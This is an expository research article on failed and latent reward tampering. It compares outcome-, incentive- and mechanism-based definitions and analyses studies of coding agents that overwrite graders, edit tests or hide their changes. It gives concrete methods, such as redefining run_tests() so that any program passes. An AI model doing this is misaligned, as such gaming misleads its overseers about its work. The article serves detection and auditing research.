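# Failed and latent reward tampering: attempts that leave observed and true reward equal

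## Tampering defined by the difference between observed and true reward

Reward tampering is interference by an artificial agent with the process that computes or records its reward. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, which changes the state of its environment, and a reward process, which may be a human supervisor or a computer program, returns a number for how well the agent is doing. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high number, though it may not reach the best possible behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes training only as a search that tends to move towards policies with higher reward, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state.

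Nothing in this loop guarantees that the number matches what the designer wanted. A scoring program can contain a bug, and a supervisor can be wrong about what happened. The agent may also gain control of the channel that carries the score.

### Observed and true reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put all these failures into one notation, on which later work on tampering builds. A dot marks the true signal and a hat the observed one. The true reward, ṙ, is what the agent's behaviour deserved by the designer's intended standard; the observed reward, r̂, is what the agent actually receives on the record. Between them stands a corruption function C, which depends on the state s:

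r̂ = Cₛ(ṙ)

Cₛ leaves the true reward ṙ unchanged in a healthy state, so the observed reward r̂ equals ṙ, but changes it in a corrupt state. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and in the shower Cₛ maps every true reward to 1.

A real example comes from 2016, when Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly and collecting reward while losing every race. On most routes through the game r̂ and ṙ agree, but in this loop r̂ is high and ṙ is 0, because the designers wanted the boat to race and it makes no progress along the track.

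The difference r̂ − ṙ is the reward gap. The 2017 paper gives a short proof that an agent cannot work it out from r̂ alone. The proof starts with any true reward function and any corruption function. It replaces the true reward with its mirror image, so that a state worth 0.9 becomes worth 0.1, and replaces the corruption function with one that flips its input back before applying the old one. The two flips cancel, so observed reward is the same in every state as before, even though the true ranking of states is reversed. Unless the designer can rule out one of these two worlds in advance, no amount of experience lets the agent tell them apart, and any agent's worst-case loss of true reward is at least half that of the worst possible agent. A researcher who has only the recorded rewards cannot tell them apart either, so measuring the gap requires a second, independent estimate of ṙ.

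The formalism attaches the corruption C to states rather than acts, so a shower that happens to short a sensor and a robot that deliberately rewires one can produce the same observed and true rewards. Everitt and colleagues intended this because they wanted to treat sensor faults, badly specified rewards and hijacked channels as a single problem.

### The outcome definition

On the outcome definition, tampering has occurred only if the agent's action caused a reward gap, meaning that r̂ − ṙ is not zero. Such a gap is necessary but may not be sufficient, since the racing boat had a large gap and never interfered with the program that kept the score. Researchers often apply the same subtraction to reward hacking, a wider category that covers unintended reward gained by any route and includes tampering as a special case.

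*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) offers a clean version of this definition. It gives coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the first set, which checks features one at a time. The researchers hold back the second set, which combines those features as real use would and adds no requirement beyond the specification. The pass rate on the visible tests serves as the observed reward r̂, and the pass rate on the held-out tests as the true reward ṙ. The "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, and Zhao and colleagues take a gap of zero to mean that no hacking is happening. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, so the visible pass rate alone was almost uninformative. The gap's 90th percentile, however,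 grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program.

Defining a gap by subtracting one reward from the other is common, but the order varies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the gap as proxy reward minus true reward, the order used here, where the proxy is the imperfect reward used in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), subtracts in the opposite order and treats tampering with the evaluator as one of several strategies for exploiting the difference.

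This definition is attractive because it only requires subtracting one score from another, without deciding what the agent wanted or whether a trained network can be said to want anything. It also fits how training works, since training strengthens whatever raised the observed reward, r̂. If r̂ equals the true reward, ṙ, the agent has received no unearned reward for training to reinforce, and the designer has lost nothing on that occasion.

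Some researchers rely on outcomes to identify tampering because they lack a better test. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world in which an agent earns reward by collecting apples. The distance between two physical blocks in that world encodes the reward, so an agent that moves the blocks changes its own reward. One trained agent ignored the apples, went straight for the blocks and carried them about. The platform measures corruption by comparing the value written to the blocks with the value the agent later reads. But Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the mechanism in working order. An agent that moves at random will also knock blocks over. The researchers advise looking at corruption and performance together and comparing both with a baseline agent.

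So a gap can appear without tampering, in current benchmarks as well as toy worlds. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) ran fourteen models on 26 long engineering tasks and found that finished work scored on average 18 points higher on the cases the agents had been given than on hidden ones. They warn that a raw gap is not evidence even of overfitting (fitting the known cases instead of the underlying task), because the hidden cases may be harder or the scoring noisy. On one task, designing concrete buildings, they could check this by scoring the best-known designs on the same two sets. The agents' gap was 0.107 larger than the gap for those designs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about half of that excess was associated with the size of the buildings in the hidden set.

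The same doubt applies to *SpecBench*. Its gap includes both programs whose features work individually but fail together, which is ordinary bad engineering, and a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of memorised test inputs. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is roughly what one would expect if much of the gap came from failed work.

A careful researcher can correct for errors of this sort because they show up in the numbers, but tampering that leaves r̂ and ṙ equal does not show up there at all.

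### Incentive and mechanism

A different approach starts from the agent's objective. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) study when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper. On their account, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. They look for such goals with causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world, diamonds for rewards, and arrows for causal influence. If a path of arrows runs from a decision through the reward function to a reward, tampering may increase the agent's observed reward. Their running example is a grid on which the agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area, but can also step on tiles that switch the value of each between −1 and +1.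 An agent that maximises observed reward sets both to +1 and then collects everything. The incentive criterion is useful for design, because an agent without the path lacks the incentive however capable it becomes. It is less useful for detecting tampering, because a path shows only that influence is possible, so a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. The incentive also depends on the agent's objective and situation rather than its behaviour, so an agent can have it while doing nothing wrong.

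The mechanism criterion classifies a case by what the agent acted on. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The targets it lists for tampering include the human feedback that trains a learned reward function, the observations that function reads, the code that implements it, and the memory register that holds the result. By this criterion, the racing boat was gaming its reward. The distinction matters in practice because gaming calls for a more accurate reward function and tampering for more secure software and hardware. But Skalse and colleagues call it somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering whose effects are visible in the state. The 2021 paper has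 a related difficulty, since stepping on a tile in its grid differs from an ordinary move only because the designer says the tiles are a reward function.

For coding agents, the label is usually easier to assign, and the mechanism criterion is in everyday use. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) has a category called "test-oracle tampering" for any change to what determines whether code is correct, such as tests, assertions and expected outputs. Gomez (2026) argues for the mechanism criterion in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* Her definition is "act-based", so a run counts as reward hacking if the agent modifies the test files, whether or not the submitted program is correct. Comparing fingerprints of each file taken before and after the run shows whether it was modified.

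Gomez gives as one reason that an outcome standard depends on somebody's later ruling about correctness, which can vary with the judge. This cuts into the main selling point of the outcome definition. Subtraction is simple, but someone has to supply ṙ first, and that may be harder than noticing that a file has changed. The choice also moves the numbers a long way. Across her four main experimental conditions the agents edited test files in 95 runs. In 70 of them the submitted program was correct. In only 10 did an edited test demonstrably pass a wrong program; in the remaining 15 the wrong program failed anyway or the run could not be judged. (Her tasks had faulty tests, some of which rejected valid answers, so an edit could even bring the recorded result closer to what the work deserved.)

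### A coding agent that can edit its tests

A simple example helps compare the three criteria. A coding agent receives a buggy program and a description of the bug. It can run commands and edit files, including the test file. When the agent submits its work, a grader runs the tests and records a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

This is close to how laboratories train such agents. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes an environment in which the agent can run commands and edit files for up to 200 turns before the test suite determines the result, and *SWE-World* (2026) uses the same all-or-nothing reward. Suppose also that the tests pass exactly when the bug is gone. Then ṙ is 1 for a real repair and 0 otherwise, and r̂ equals ṙ if nobody interferes.

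If the agent repairs the bug, observed and true reward are both 1. If the agent instead leaves the bug in place and replaces the failing check in the test file with one that always succeeds, the tests pass and observed reward is still 1, but true reward is 0, so the gap is 1. This is tampering by every criterion, because there is a gap, the edit was a means to more reward, and the agent acted on the machinery that computes reward.

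In another version of this example, the only difference is that the grader replaces the agent's test file with a clean copy of the original before scoring. The agent makes the same edit and submits the same broken program, but the original tests run and fail. Observed reward and true reward are both 0, so there is no gap between them.

In *OWE-Bench*, Cole and colleagues found attempts to exploit the scoring in 38 of 2,912 trials, counting every trial in which the agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended work. Some of these agents looked for hidden answers or loopholes in the task. Others tampered with the grader, but this never raised a score because the grader works from its own clean copy of the code. One model, Inkling, tried to hide changes it had made outside the permitted folders by altering the tool that collects an agent's changes, but it gained nothing.

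Other researchers include such cases in their categories. *FrogNano* (2026) flags submissions that change only test files as reward hacking and notes that they are "usually ineffective". *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports attempts, exploits and successful exploits as separate tiers. Its attempt tier is loose, since it relies on a language model's suspicion score for each run and includes questionable probing as well as real efforts to cheat.

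Under the outcome definition, the agent whose edit the grader discarded did not tamper. The incentive criterion, read strictly, gives the same result, because an edit that the grader will discard is not a means to reward. It gives the opposite result only if we judge by what the agent expected rather than by what was true. Under the mechanism criterion, the answer depends on whether a test file that the grader was never going to read is still part of the machinery. Yet the agent typed the same commands in both versions of the story, and the gap between observed and true reward was 0 instead of 1 only because the grader restored a file.

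## How an attempt can leave observed and true reward equal

Restoring the test file is only one way to keep observed and true reward equal. They might also stay equal because the coding agent makes a mistake when it tries to tamper, tampers with a test it would have passed anyway, or never gets a chance to tamper. An attempt is any act aimed at changing how a grader computes or records reward, whether or not it works.

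### Four cases without a gap

As before, the agent has a buggy program, the tests pass exactly when the bug is gone, and r̂ and ṙ are each either 1 or 0.

A blocked attempt is one that a safeguard stops, like the edit that the grader discarded, which left r̂ = 0 and ṙ = 0. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built the benchmark in *RewardHackingAgents* around such safeguards. Their agents edit machine-learning code to raise a test metric, and the script that computes the metric is in the same workspace. The researchers count an attempt whenever an agent proposes or applies a patch that changes how the script computes or reports the metric. In the locked settings, the software computes a trusted metric from a clean copy outside the workspace and records it as the reported metric, so r̂ and ṙ are equal by construction. Their difference would be zero whether an agent patched the script every time or never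 touched it. Atinafu and Cohen can tell these two agents apart only because they also log the patches.

A botched attempt fails because of the agent's own error, not a safeguard. Suppose the agent edits a copy of the test file in the wrong folder. The real tests run and fail, and again r̂ = 0 and ṙ = 0. Such mistakes occur in practice. In *BenchShield* (2026), a study of reward hacking in agent benchmarks, roughly half of one group of annotators' notes describe attempts that relied on a workspace feature the scoring program never used. The annotators could settle these cases only because the reward records and the scoring program's output had been kept.

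Some botched attempts do produce a gap, but they make the observed reward lower than the true reward. If the agent fixes the bug and then makes a typo in the test file that crashes the tests, r̂ is 0 and ṙ is 1. Under a literal reading of the outcome definition, this agent is a tamperer because r̂ − ṙ is −1, while the agent that edited the wrong copy is not.

In a redundant attempt, the agent tampers even though its work would have earned full reward anyway. The agent repairs the bug and then, perhaps as insurance, replaces the check with one that always succeeds, so r̂ = 1 and ṙ = 1. The new check's corruption function, Cₛ, maps true rewards of 0 and 1 both to 1, as the shower does for the house robot in the 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues. The grader is corrupt because it changes a true reward of 0, but the gap, Cₛ(ṙ) − ṙ, is zero at ṙ = 1. Measuring the gap tests the corruption function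 only at the true reward the agent earned. If the repair had been wrong, the edited check would have hidden the failure by still returning 1.

In latent tampering, the agent is disposed to tamper if it gets the chance but has not yet tried. Suppose the agent can read the test file but not change it. If it fixes the bug, r̂ and ṙ are both 1, and if it fails, both are 0. A log of file changes would show tampering attempts in the other three cases, but here it looks the same as an honest agent's.

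| Case | What the agent does | r̂ | ṙ | r̂ − ṙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tampering | Leaves the bug, replaces the check | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocked attempt | The same, but the grader restores the file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Botched attempt | Leaves the bug, edits the wrong copy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant attempt | Repairs the bug, also replaces the check | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent tampering | Repairs the bug, cannot edit the tests | 1 | 1 | 0 |

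The cases can overlap. If an agent fixes the bug and also edits a file that the grader then restores, its tampering attempt is both blocked and redundant.

### The chance of a gap on one task

A gap from tampering needs four things to happen together, so its probability on one task is a product of four factors:

P(gap) = o × a × s × u

- o is the chance that an opportunity exists, meaning that some act open to the agent could, safeguards aside, change its observed reward without earning it.
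- a is the chance that the agent tries, given the opportunity.
- s is the chance that the interference takes effect, given the try.
- u is the chance that honest work would have scored lower, given all that.

"Honest work" in the last factor means the work the agent submitted, scored by the untouched tests. Observed and true reward therefore still differ if the agent could have repaired the bug but did not. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying them does not require them to be independent.

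This model is for exposition and leaves out partial scores, negative gaps and gaps caused by ordinary bugs in the grader. It does show the step at which each case fails to produce a gap. In latent tampering, a is high but the task happens to offer no opportunity. Blocked and botched attempts fail at s, and redundant ones fail at u.

The model also holds only if the tests score the work correctly. With the faulty tests in Gomez's tasks, the last factor is wrong. An edit that lets a correct program pass a faulty test raises r̂ from 0 to 1, so honest work would have scored lower, but observed and true reward are still equal. Some of the 70 edits she found alongside correct programs may have been of this kind, and so not redundant in the strict sense. Such edits could be common, since the measured success rate rose by 21 percentage points on average across her eight models when Gomez checked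 programs with independently written validators.

Suppose two invented agents each have an opportunity to tamper on every task, so that o = 1. The weak agent tries often but rarely succeeds, with a = 0.6, s = 0.05 and u = 0.7. The strong agent seldom tries but usually succeeds, with a = 0.1, s = 0.9 and u = 0.5.

Over 1,000 tasks, the weak agent makes 600 tampering attempts. Only 30 take effect, and the program was wrong in 21 of those, so observed and true reward differ on 2.1% of tasks. The strong agent makes 100 attempts, of which 90 take effect. The program was wrong in 45 of those, so the rewards differ on 4.5% of tasks. The outcome measure ranks the weak agent as safer, although it attempts tampering six times as often.

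For some purposes that ranking is correct. Someone who wants to know how many of the recorded scores are false should prefer the weak agent. But the gap rate is a poor guide to how readily each agent tampers, because recovering a from it means dividing by the other three factors. Of the weak agent's attempts, 3.5% leave a gap; of the strong agent's, 45% do. (All of these factors may also shift when a more capable system takes the agent's place.)

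Choosing a better denominator helps only a little. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses the outcome definition in a setting where ṙ is exact. A model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, and it can rewrite both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer. A run counts as reward hacking if it passes the test (r̂ = 1) with an expression that fails the original problem (ṙ = 0). For ordinary coding problems, the researchers counted confirmed cheating only among solutions that passed the visible tests, because they consider a failing sample "not informative about reward hacking". If failing solutions were included, they point out, a model that failed every visible test would have a hacking rate of zero without having shown any resistance to hacking.

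Counting gaps only among passes is a reasonable way to set aside honest failures, but it also discards failed attempts. Suppose each invented agent writes a correct program equally often whether or not it tampers, 30% of the time for the weak agent and 50% for the strong one. The weak agent then passes 321 tasks in 1,000 and the strong one 545. Among those passes, the gap rate is 6.5% for the weak agent and 8.3% for the strong one. The two rates are closer together, but the weak agent's is still lower.

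### Whether "tamper" is a success verb

A defender of the outcome definition can accept this arithmetic and reply that failed tampering is not tampering. "Kill" is a success verb, because nobody has killed unless something has died. If "tamper" works the same way, a measure of tampering should exclude an agent that tried and failed to change its reward.

Gilbert Ryle separated verbs of success or achievement from "hunt" or "try" verbs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*. Healing is an achievement, whereas a doctor can treat a patient who gets no better. Some AI researchers define reward tampering as an achievement. The glossary in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) applies the term when the reward that reaches the learning algorithm is high but the reward the developers defined on paper is low.

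Ordinary usage gives this reading only limited support. The American Heritage Dictionary's entry for *tamper* includes improper or secret actions "as in an effort to influence an outcome", such as tampering with a jury. Merriam-Webster's entry gives a legal sense, "to bring improper influence to bear", that does not mention a result, and Dictionary.com's includes "to attempt to influence or corrupt". Even where the verb does require success, it seems to require only a change to the thing tampered with. Someone who tampers with a car's brakes has to alter them, but the car need not crash. By that standard, the agent whose edit the grader discarded did tamper with the test file.

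If "tamper" applies only when the reward changes, the weak agent's 579 attempts that left no gap between observed and true reward need another name, such as "attempted tampering". But that definition is no reason to leave them out of the count. Police still investigate someone who shoots and misses, even though "kill" applies only when the victim dies.

### A true reward that penalises the act

We could also keep the definition and change ṙ, the true reward. Few designers want an agent to edit its tests, even when the edit achieves nothing, so we could subtract a penalty p from ṙ whenever the agent attempts to tamper. The blocked and botched attempts would then have r̂ = 0 and ṙ = −p, and the redundant attempt would have r̂ = 1 and ṙ = 1 − p, so observed reward would exceed true reward by p in all three cases. Latent tampering would still leave the two equal, because there is no act to penalise.

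In Skalse and colleagues' formalism, reward can depend on actions as well as states, so a reward function can penalise an edit directly, even if the grader later erases every trace of it.

Somebody has to recognise the attempt before anyone can calculate ṙ. The gap between r̂ and ṙ is therefore p wherever a researcher has already found an attempt, and calculating it adds nothing to that finding. The outcome definition was attractive because it seemed to avoid having to judge whether an attempt had occurred.

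Everitt and colleagues' 2021 definition of tampering also depends on conditions from the designer. They say that an agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by causing a condition the designer relied on to fail. In one version of their grid of rocks and diamonds, the initial reward function is wrong, and a user corrects it when the agent passes. The designer relies on the agent not walking around the user and not stepping on the tiles that set the rewards. Unless the designer supplies such conditions, nobody can tell from the agent's moves whether it has tampered.

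*Countdown-Code* implements the penalty. During training, Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward from 1 to 1 − p when a run passed the test with a wrong expression, with p set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. They argue that this does not require an exact check of every answer. In their task, a wrong expression can pass only if the model has altered a file, and comparing the files before and after the run reveals the change.

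However, the implication holds in only one direction. A model can alter the test file and also write a correct expression. The reward formula gives that run a 1, but the file comparison flags it, so the two methods disagree on exactly these redundant attempts. Someone must decide whether to penalize the act of tampering or its result. The formula gives failed tampering attempts a 0, the same as honest failures.

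When comparing files is not enough, another language model may have to recognise the attempt. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes a prompt for such a judge. It tells the judge to score a response from 0 to 10 based on what the response does, and to distrust its explanations. But the scale also depends on the quality of the work. A 7 describes a response that makes little genuine attempt to complete the task, which does not fit an agent that repaired the bug and then edited the tests.

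If a detector is good enough to supply the penalty, a laboratory can also build it into the grader. r̂ then falls by p along with ṙ, and the gap disappears again even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Cole and colleagues made a correction of this sort in *OWE-Bench*, setting the scores to zero for the eight of 38 exploit attempts that had earned some reward. The other 30 had already scored zero.

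### An expected gap over many environments

The last defence gives up on the single run and asks what the agent would do across a range of situations. Choose a collection D of environments, give each environment e a weight D(e) so that the weights add up to 1, and hold the agent's policy π fixed. The expected gap is

G(π) = Σₑ D(e) × E[r̂ − ṙ | π, e]

where E is the average over repeated runs in one environment. An agent can now have a positive score even though r̂ equalled ṙ on every task anyone has watched.

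This captures many of the missed cases. If D includes graders that do not restore the test file, the blocked edit works in some of them. Including harder bugs captures the redundant attempt, provided the agent still edits the tests when its repair is wrong. Including environments where the agent can write to the test file captures latent tampering, which the penalty could not do.

Botched attempts are harder to handle. An agent that edited the wrong folder had a false belief about its surroundings, and D can include environments where that belief is true. But if an agent garbles every edit it makes, its expected gap stays at zero or below however often it tries, unless D includes environments where tampering is easy enough for it to succeed.

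The choice of environments can also decide which agent looks safer. Suppose the weak and strong agents described earlier also face easy tasks, on which tampering takes no skill, so that s = 1 for both. With a and u unchanged, the weak agent has a gap on 42% of these tasks and the strong one on 5%. If easy tasks make up 5% of D, the expected gaps are 4.1% for the weak agent and 4.5% for the strong one, so the weak agent still ranks as safer. If they make up 10%, the expected gaps are 6.1% and 4.6%, and the ranking reverses. The two agents are equal when easy tasks make up about 6% of D, and the agents' own properties don't determine which share is right.

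Real averages are just as sensitive to which tasks are included. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents three kinds of prediction task, each with a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but fails on a hidden one. The shortcuts are in the data, so taking one is reward hacking but not tampering. Judges labelled 82.5% of runs as hacking when the training and public test data shared, for example, the same users or devices, and 72.5% when the test data contained near-copies of training examples. When the labels were coin flips, so there was nothing to learn, the rate was 16.3%. The overall rate was 57.1%, but it rises to 77.5% without the coin-flip tasks.

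The low rate on the coin-flip tasks is partly due to a judging rule based on outcomes. Agents often read the test labels and used them to choose between models, although their instructions allowed them to use the labels only through the official scorer. The researchers told the judges not to count reading the labels as hacking in itself if the submitted solution did not contain the leak and performed near chance on the hidden set.

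Researchers can also average only over the opportunities they have thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants two known hacks, a hidden solution and readable tests, in a suite of 89 tasks. An agent that cheats in some other way is counted as honest, so the measured rates are lower bounds. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, recommends that reports of hacking rates state what opportunity the agents had to inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

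Including every possible environment in D does not avoid the choice, as the mirror worlds in the 2017 proof by Everitt and colleagues show. A mirror world replaces the true reward ṙ with 1 − ṙ and keeps the observed reward r̂ the same. If D gives each world and its mirror image equal weight, any agent's true reward averages ½ per step, so its expected gap is its average observed reward minus ½. A robot that earns a high observed reward by baking cakes then has the same expected gap as one that earns it by standing in the shower, because D includes worlds where the cake reward is the corrupt one.

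A usable D must therefore leave out some environments, and researchers will have runs from only a few of those it includes. They have to use those runs to estimate the gap between observed and true reward in the others. If the grader restored the test file in every run, every recorded gap was zero, and the researchers' main reason to expect a positive gap elsewhere is that the agent tried to edit the file.

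## Tampering alongside correct answers in training experiments

Researchers can count tampering attempts and reward gaps separately if nothing blocks the attempts and they recheck every answer with tests the model cannot touch. Wong and colleagues (2025) built such an experiment in *Steering RL Training*, using LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, and Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters. Their results and those of a later study in the same environment bear on one of the main arguments for the outcome definition, which is that training has no unearned reward to reinforce when r̂ equals ṙ.

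### A grader that a response can replace

The prompt sets a programming problem and mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. The environment defines this function, which contains the real test cases, and then runs the model's code. In Python a later definition overwrites an earlier one, so a response that contains its own run_tests() replaces the grader's. The prompt does not mention this loophole, which Wong and colleagues think resembles mistakes researchers make when they build coding environments.

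The model used the loophole in several ways. Some of its replacement functions returned immediately without testing anything. Others printed results instead of checking them, tested only the simple examples from the problem statement, or contained wrong expected values that matched the output of the model's own program.

A response earns 3.5 if the program passes whichever run_tests() is in force, and 0.5 if it fails but the code is in the right format. The researchers also run LeetCode's real tests on every program to determine the true reward. They label a response an "attempt" if it defines run_tests(), for whatever reason. A strict hack passes its own run_tests() but fails the real tests, so r̂ = 3.5, ṙ = 0.5 and the gap is 3. A correct answer with an attempt passes the real tests but defines run_tests() anyway, so the attempt is redundant and there is no gap. A failed attempt defines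 run_tests() and still does not pass. This report calls it botched because nothing in the environment blocks it. The remaining responses don't define the function and are either right or wrong.

Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of responses. In every run it discovered the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its responses on held-out problems were strict hacks and another 14% were correct answers with an attempt, so about 93% of responses tried to replace the grader. For this evaluation, the researchers drew other function names at random from a list of ten to make sure the model had not just memorised one name. Training without the loophole left the hacking rate at about zero.

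The outcome definition misses only 14 of those 93 points here because the model had largely stopped solving the problems. Towards the end of some runs, correct answers with an attempt declined and strict hacks replaced them. Once a model reliably supplies a test function that passes anything, a wrong program receives the same 3.5 reward as a correct one, so training no longer rewards correct work. The gap rate rose at this stage even though nearly every response already contained an attempt.

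### Strict hacks follow the difficulty of the problem

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied an earlier stage of the same process, when the model was still solving many of the problems. They started from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) 80 steps into a run, when 24.2% of training responses were strict hacks, and trained it for another 40 steps under various auditing systems. In the last ten steps of a run without audits, 98.28% of the model's 2,560 responses contained an attempt. Subtracting the strict hacks and the correct answers with an attempt leaves 7.93% of responses as failed attempts.

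| Response | Reward gap | Share of late responses |
|---|---|---|
| Strict hack | 3 | 53.40% |
| Correct, with an attempt | 0 | 36.95% |
| Failed attempt | 0 | 7.93% |
| Correct, no attempt | 0 | 0.00% |
| Wrong, no attempt | 0 | 1.72% |

All 946 of this model's correct programs came with a replacement grader. Someone who measured only r̂ − ṙ would miss this and conclude that the model tampers about half the time and solves more than a third of its problems honestly.

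In most of the other runs, an audit ran the real tests on about a third of the passing responses and cut the reward of any strict hack it found. It did not penalize correct answers, even those that contained a tampering attempt. Li and colleagues compared random audits, which took problems in random order and checked all the passing responses to each, with targeted audits, which started with the problems on which the fewest responses had passed. With the same penalty and budget rule, targeted audits removed hacking within about ten steps, while hacking spread under random audits.

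The researchers then tested the resulting models on 353 problems not used in reinforcement learning, collecting 16 responses to each. They sorted the problems roughly into thirds by how often the starting checkpoint had solved them. The figures below are percentages of responses, and each figure for the audited models combines three training runs.

| Model | Problems | Correct | Strict hacks | Attempts |
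|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Easiest third | 100.00 | 0.00 | 15.12 |
| Starting checkpoint | Hardest third | 51.95 | 7.68 | 30.30 |
| Random audits | Easiest third | 97.47 | 1.90 | 98.60 |
| Random audits | Hardest third | 60.27 | 31.83 | 94.00 |
| Targeted audits | Easiest third | 98.31 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Targeted audits | Hardest third | 60.37 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

For the randomly audited models, the strict-hack rate is almost 17 times as high on the hardest third of problems as on the easiest, although the attempt rate is slightly lower. This is because only a wrong response can be a strict hack, and the models got 39.73% of the hardest problems wrong, compared with 2.53% of the easiest. About 80% of the wrong answers on the hardest problems were strict hacks, compared with about 75% on the easiest, which gives strict-hack rates of 31.83% and 1.90%. The replacement grader accepted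 a similar share of wrong answers in both groups, so nearly all of the difference comes from how often the models were wrong. In both groups, the opportunity to tamper was always there and the model nearly always took it, so of the four factors introduced earlier, only u changed much, the chance that honest work would have scored lower.

On the easiest third, the gap barely separates a model that almost always replaces the grader from one that almost never does. Their strict-hack rates are 1.90% and 0.00%, and their shares of correct answers are within a percentage point of each other. Their attempt rates are 98.60% and 0.02%. A benchmark made up of such problems would report that both models are nearly clean. (A more capable model would find more problems easy, which matters for predicting successors.)

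At the starting checkpoint, the attempt rate depended on difficulty. The model always solved the easiest problems, so its strict-hack rate there had to be zero, yet about one in seven of its responses to them contained an attempt. On the hardest third of problems, it attempted twice as often, perhaps because it had so far learned to tamper mainly where tampering increased its reward. By the end of training with random audits, the attempt rate no longer depended on difficulty, and the model was replacing the grader even on problems where it had nothing to gain.

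### How training reinforces a redundant attempt

Training makes redundant attempts more common because of how the method assigns credit, even though a correct program earns 3.5 with or without a replacement grader.

Both groups of researchers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, 16 in this environment. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes everything in a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, including parts that had nothing to do with the reward. GRPO doesn't identify which lines of code earned the reward, so a redundant run_tests() gets the same credit as the program above it.

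That alone would not favour attempts, because correct answers without an attempt get the same credit. The preference comes from attempts that make incorrect programs pass. Suppose that in a group of 16 responses, eight define run_tests() and eight do not, and that this choice does not affect the quality of the program, so two programs in each set are correct. If every replacement grader works, all eight attempts pass and earn 3.5, but only two of the other eight responses do. The average reward is 2.375, which gives each passing response an advantage of +1.125 and each failing one −1.875. The advantages total +9 for the responses with an attempt and −9 for those without.

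The update therefore makes the model more likely to define run_tests(). Most of this increase comes from the six strict hacks, but the two redundant attempts also contribute. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so behavior it learns on hard problems can also appear on easy ones.

The easy problems then do nothing to discourage redundant tampering attempts, so the attempts persist. If all 16 responses to a problem pass, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so that problem has no effect on training.

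The training method attaches the reward to the whole response, including the act of tampering. The argument that r̂ = ṙ leaves nothing to reinforce is therefore wrong, even though the reward was earned.

The obvious remedy is to find every strict hack and deal with it. There are several ways to do this, and they have very different effects on attempts. The next table works them out for the same invented group. (Li and colleagues also divide each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group in this environment. That changes the size of these sums but not their signs.)

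| Treatment of the six strict hacks | Reward for a strict hack | Total advantage, with an attempt | Total advantage, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | +9 | −9 |
| Remove them from training | none | +3.6 | −3.6 |
| Give them the ordinary failure reward | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Give them a stronger penalty | −2.5 | −9 | +9 |

Screening, Wong and colleagues' term for removing strict hacks from training, still leaves a push towards attempts because it makes them correlate with correctness. It removes the six wrong programs that came with an attempt but keeps the six without one. Among the remaining responses, both of those with an attempt are correct, compared with two of the eight without.

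Wong and colleagues saw something similar when they used a perfectly accurate monitor to screen out every strict hack. They expected hacking to disappear, but attempts persisted and grew, and strict hacks slowly returned, reaching 0.9% in the final evaluation. Their explanation is more general, that screening does not remove behaviour correlated with hacking. The selection effect in the table is one way that could happen, although they did not test for it. The intervention would still have looked almost completely successful on an outcome measure.

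Giving a strict hack the ordinary failure reward makes r̂ equal to ṙ on every response, so it is the natural correction under the outcome definition. In the invented group, it has no net effect on attempts, because a wrong program earns 0.5 and a correct one earns 3.5, with or without a replacement grader. If the model already has a habit of attempting to tamper, this correction gives it no particular reason to stop.

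Li and colleagues tried this with an audit of every passing response. In three runs from the same checkpoint, strict hacks made up 21.09%, 1.37% and 8.36% of late responses, and attempts made up 43.01%, 1.80% and 15.08%. We would expect a spread this wide if chance mostly determined how common attempts became, but three runs are too few to establish that. In the first run, about two-fifths of the correct answers still contained an attempt.

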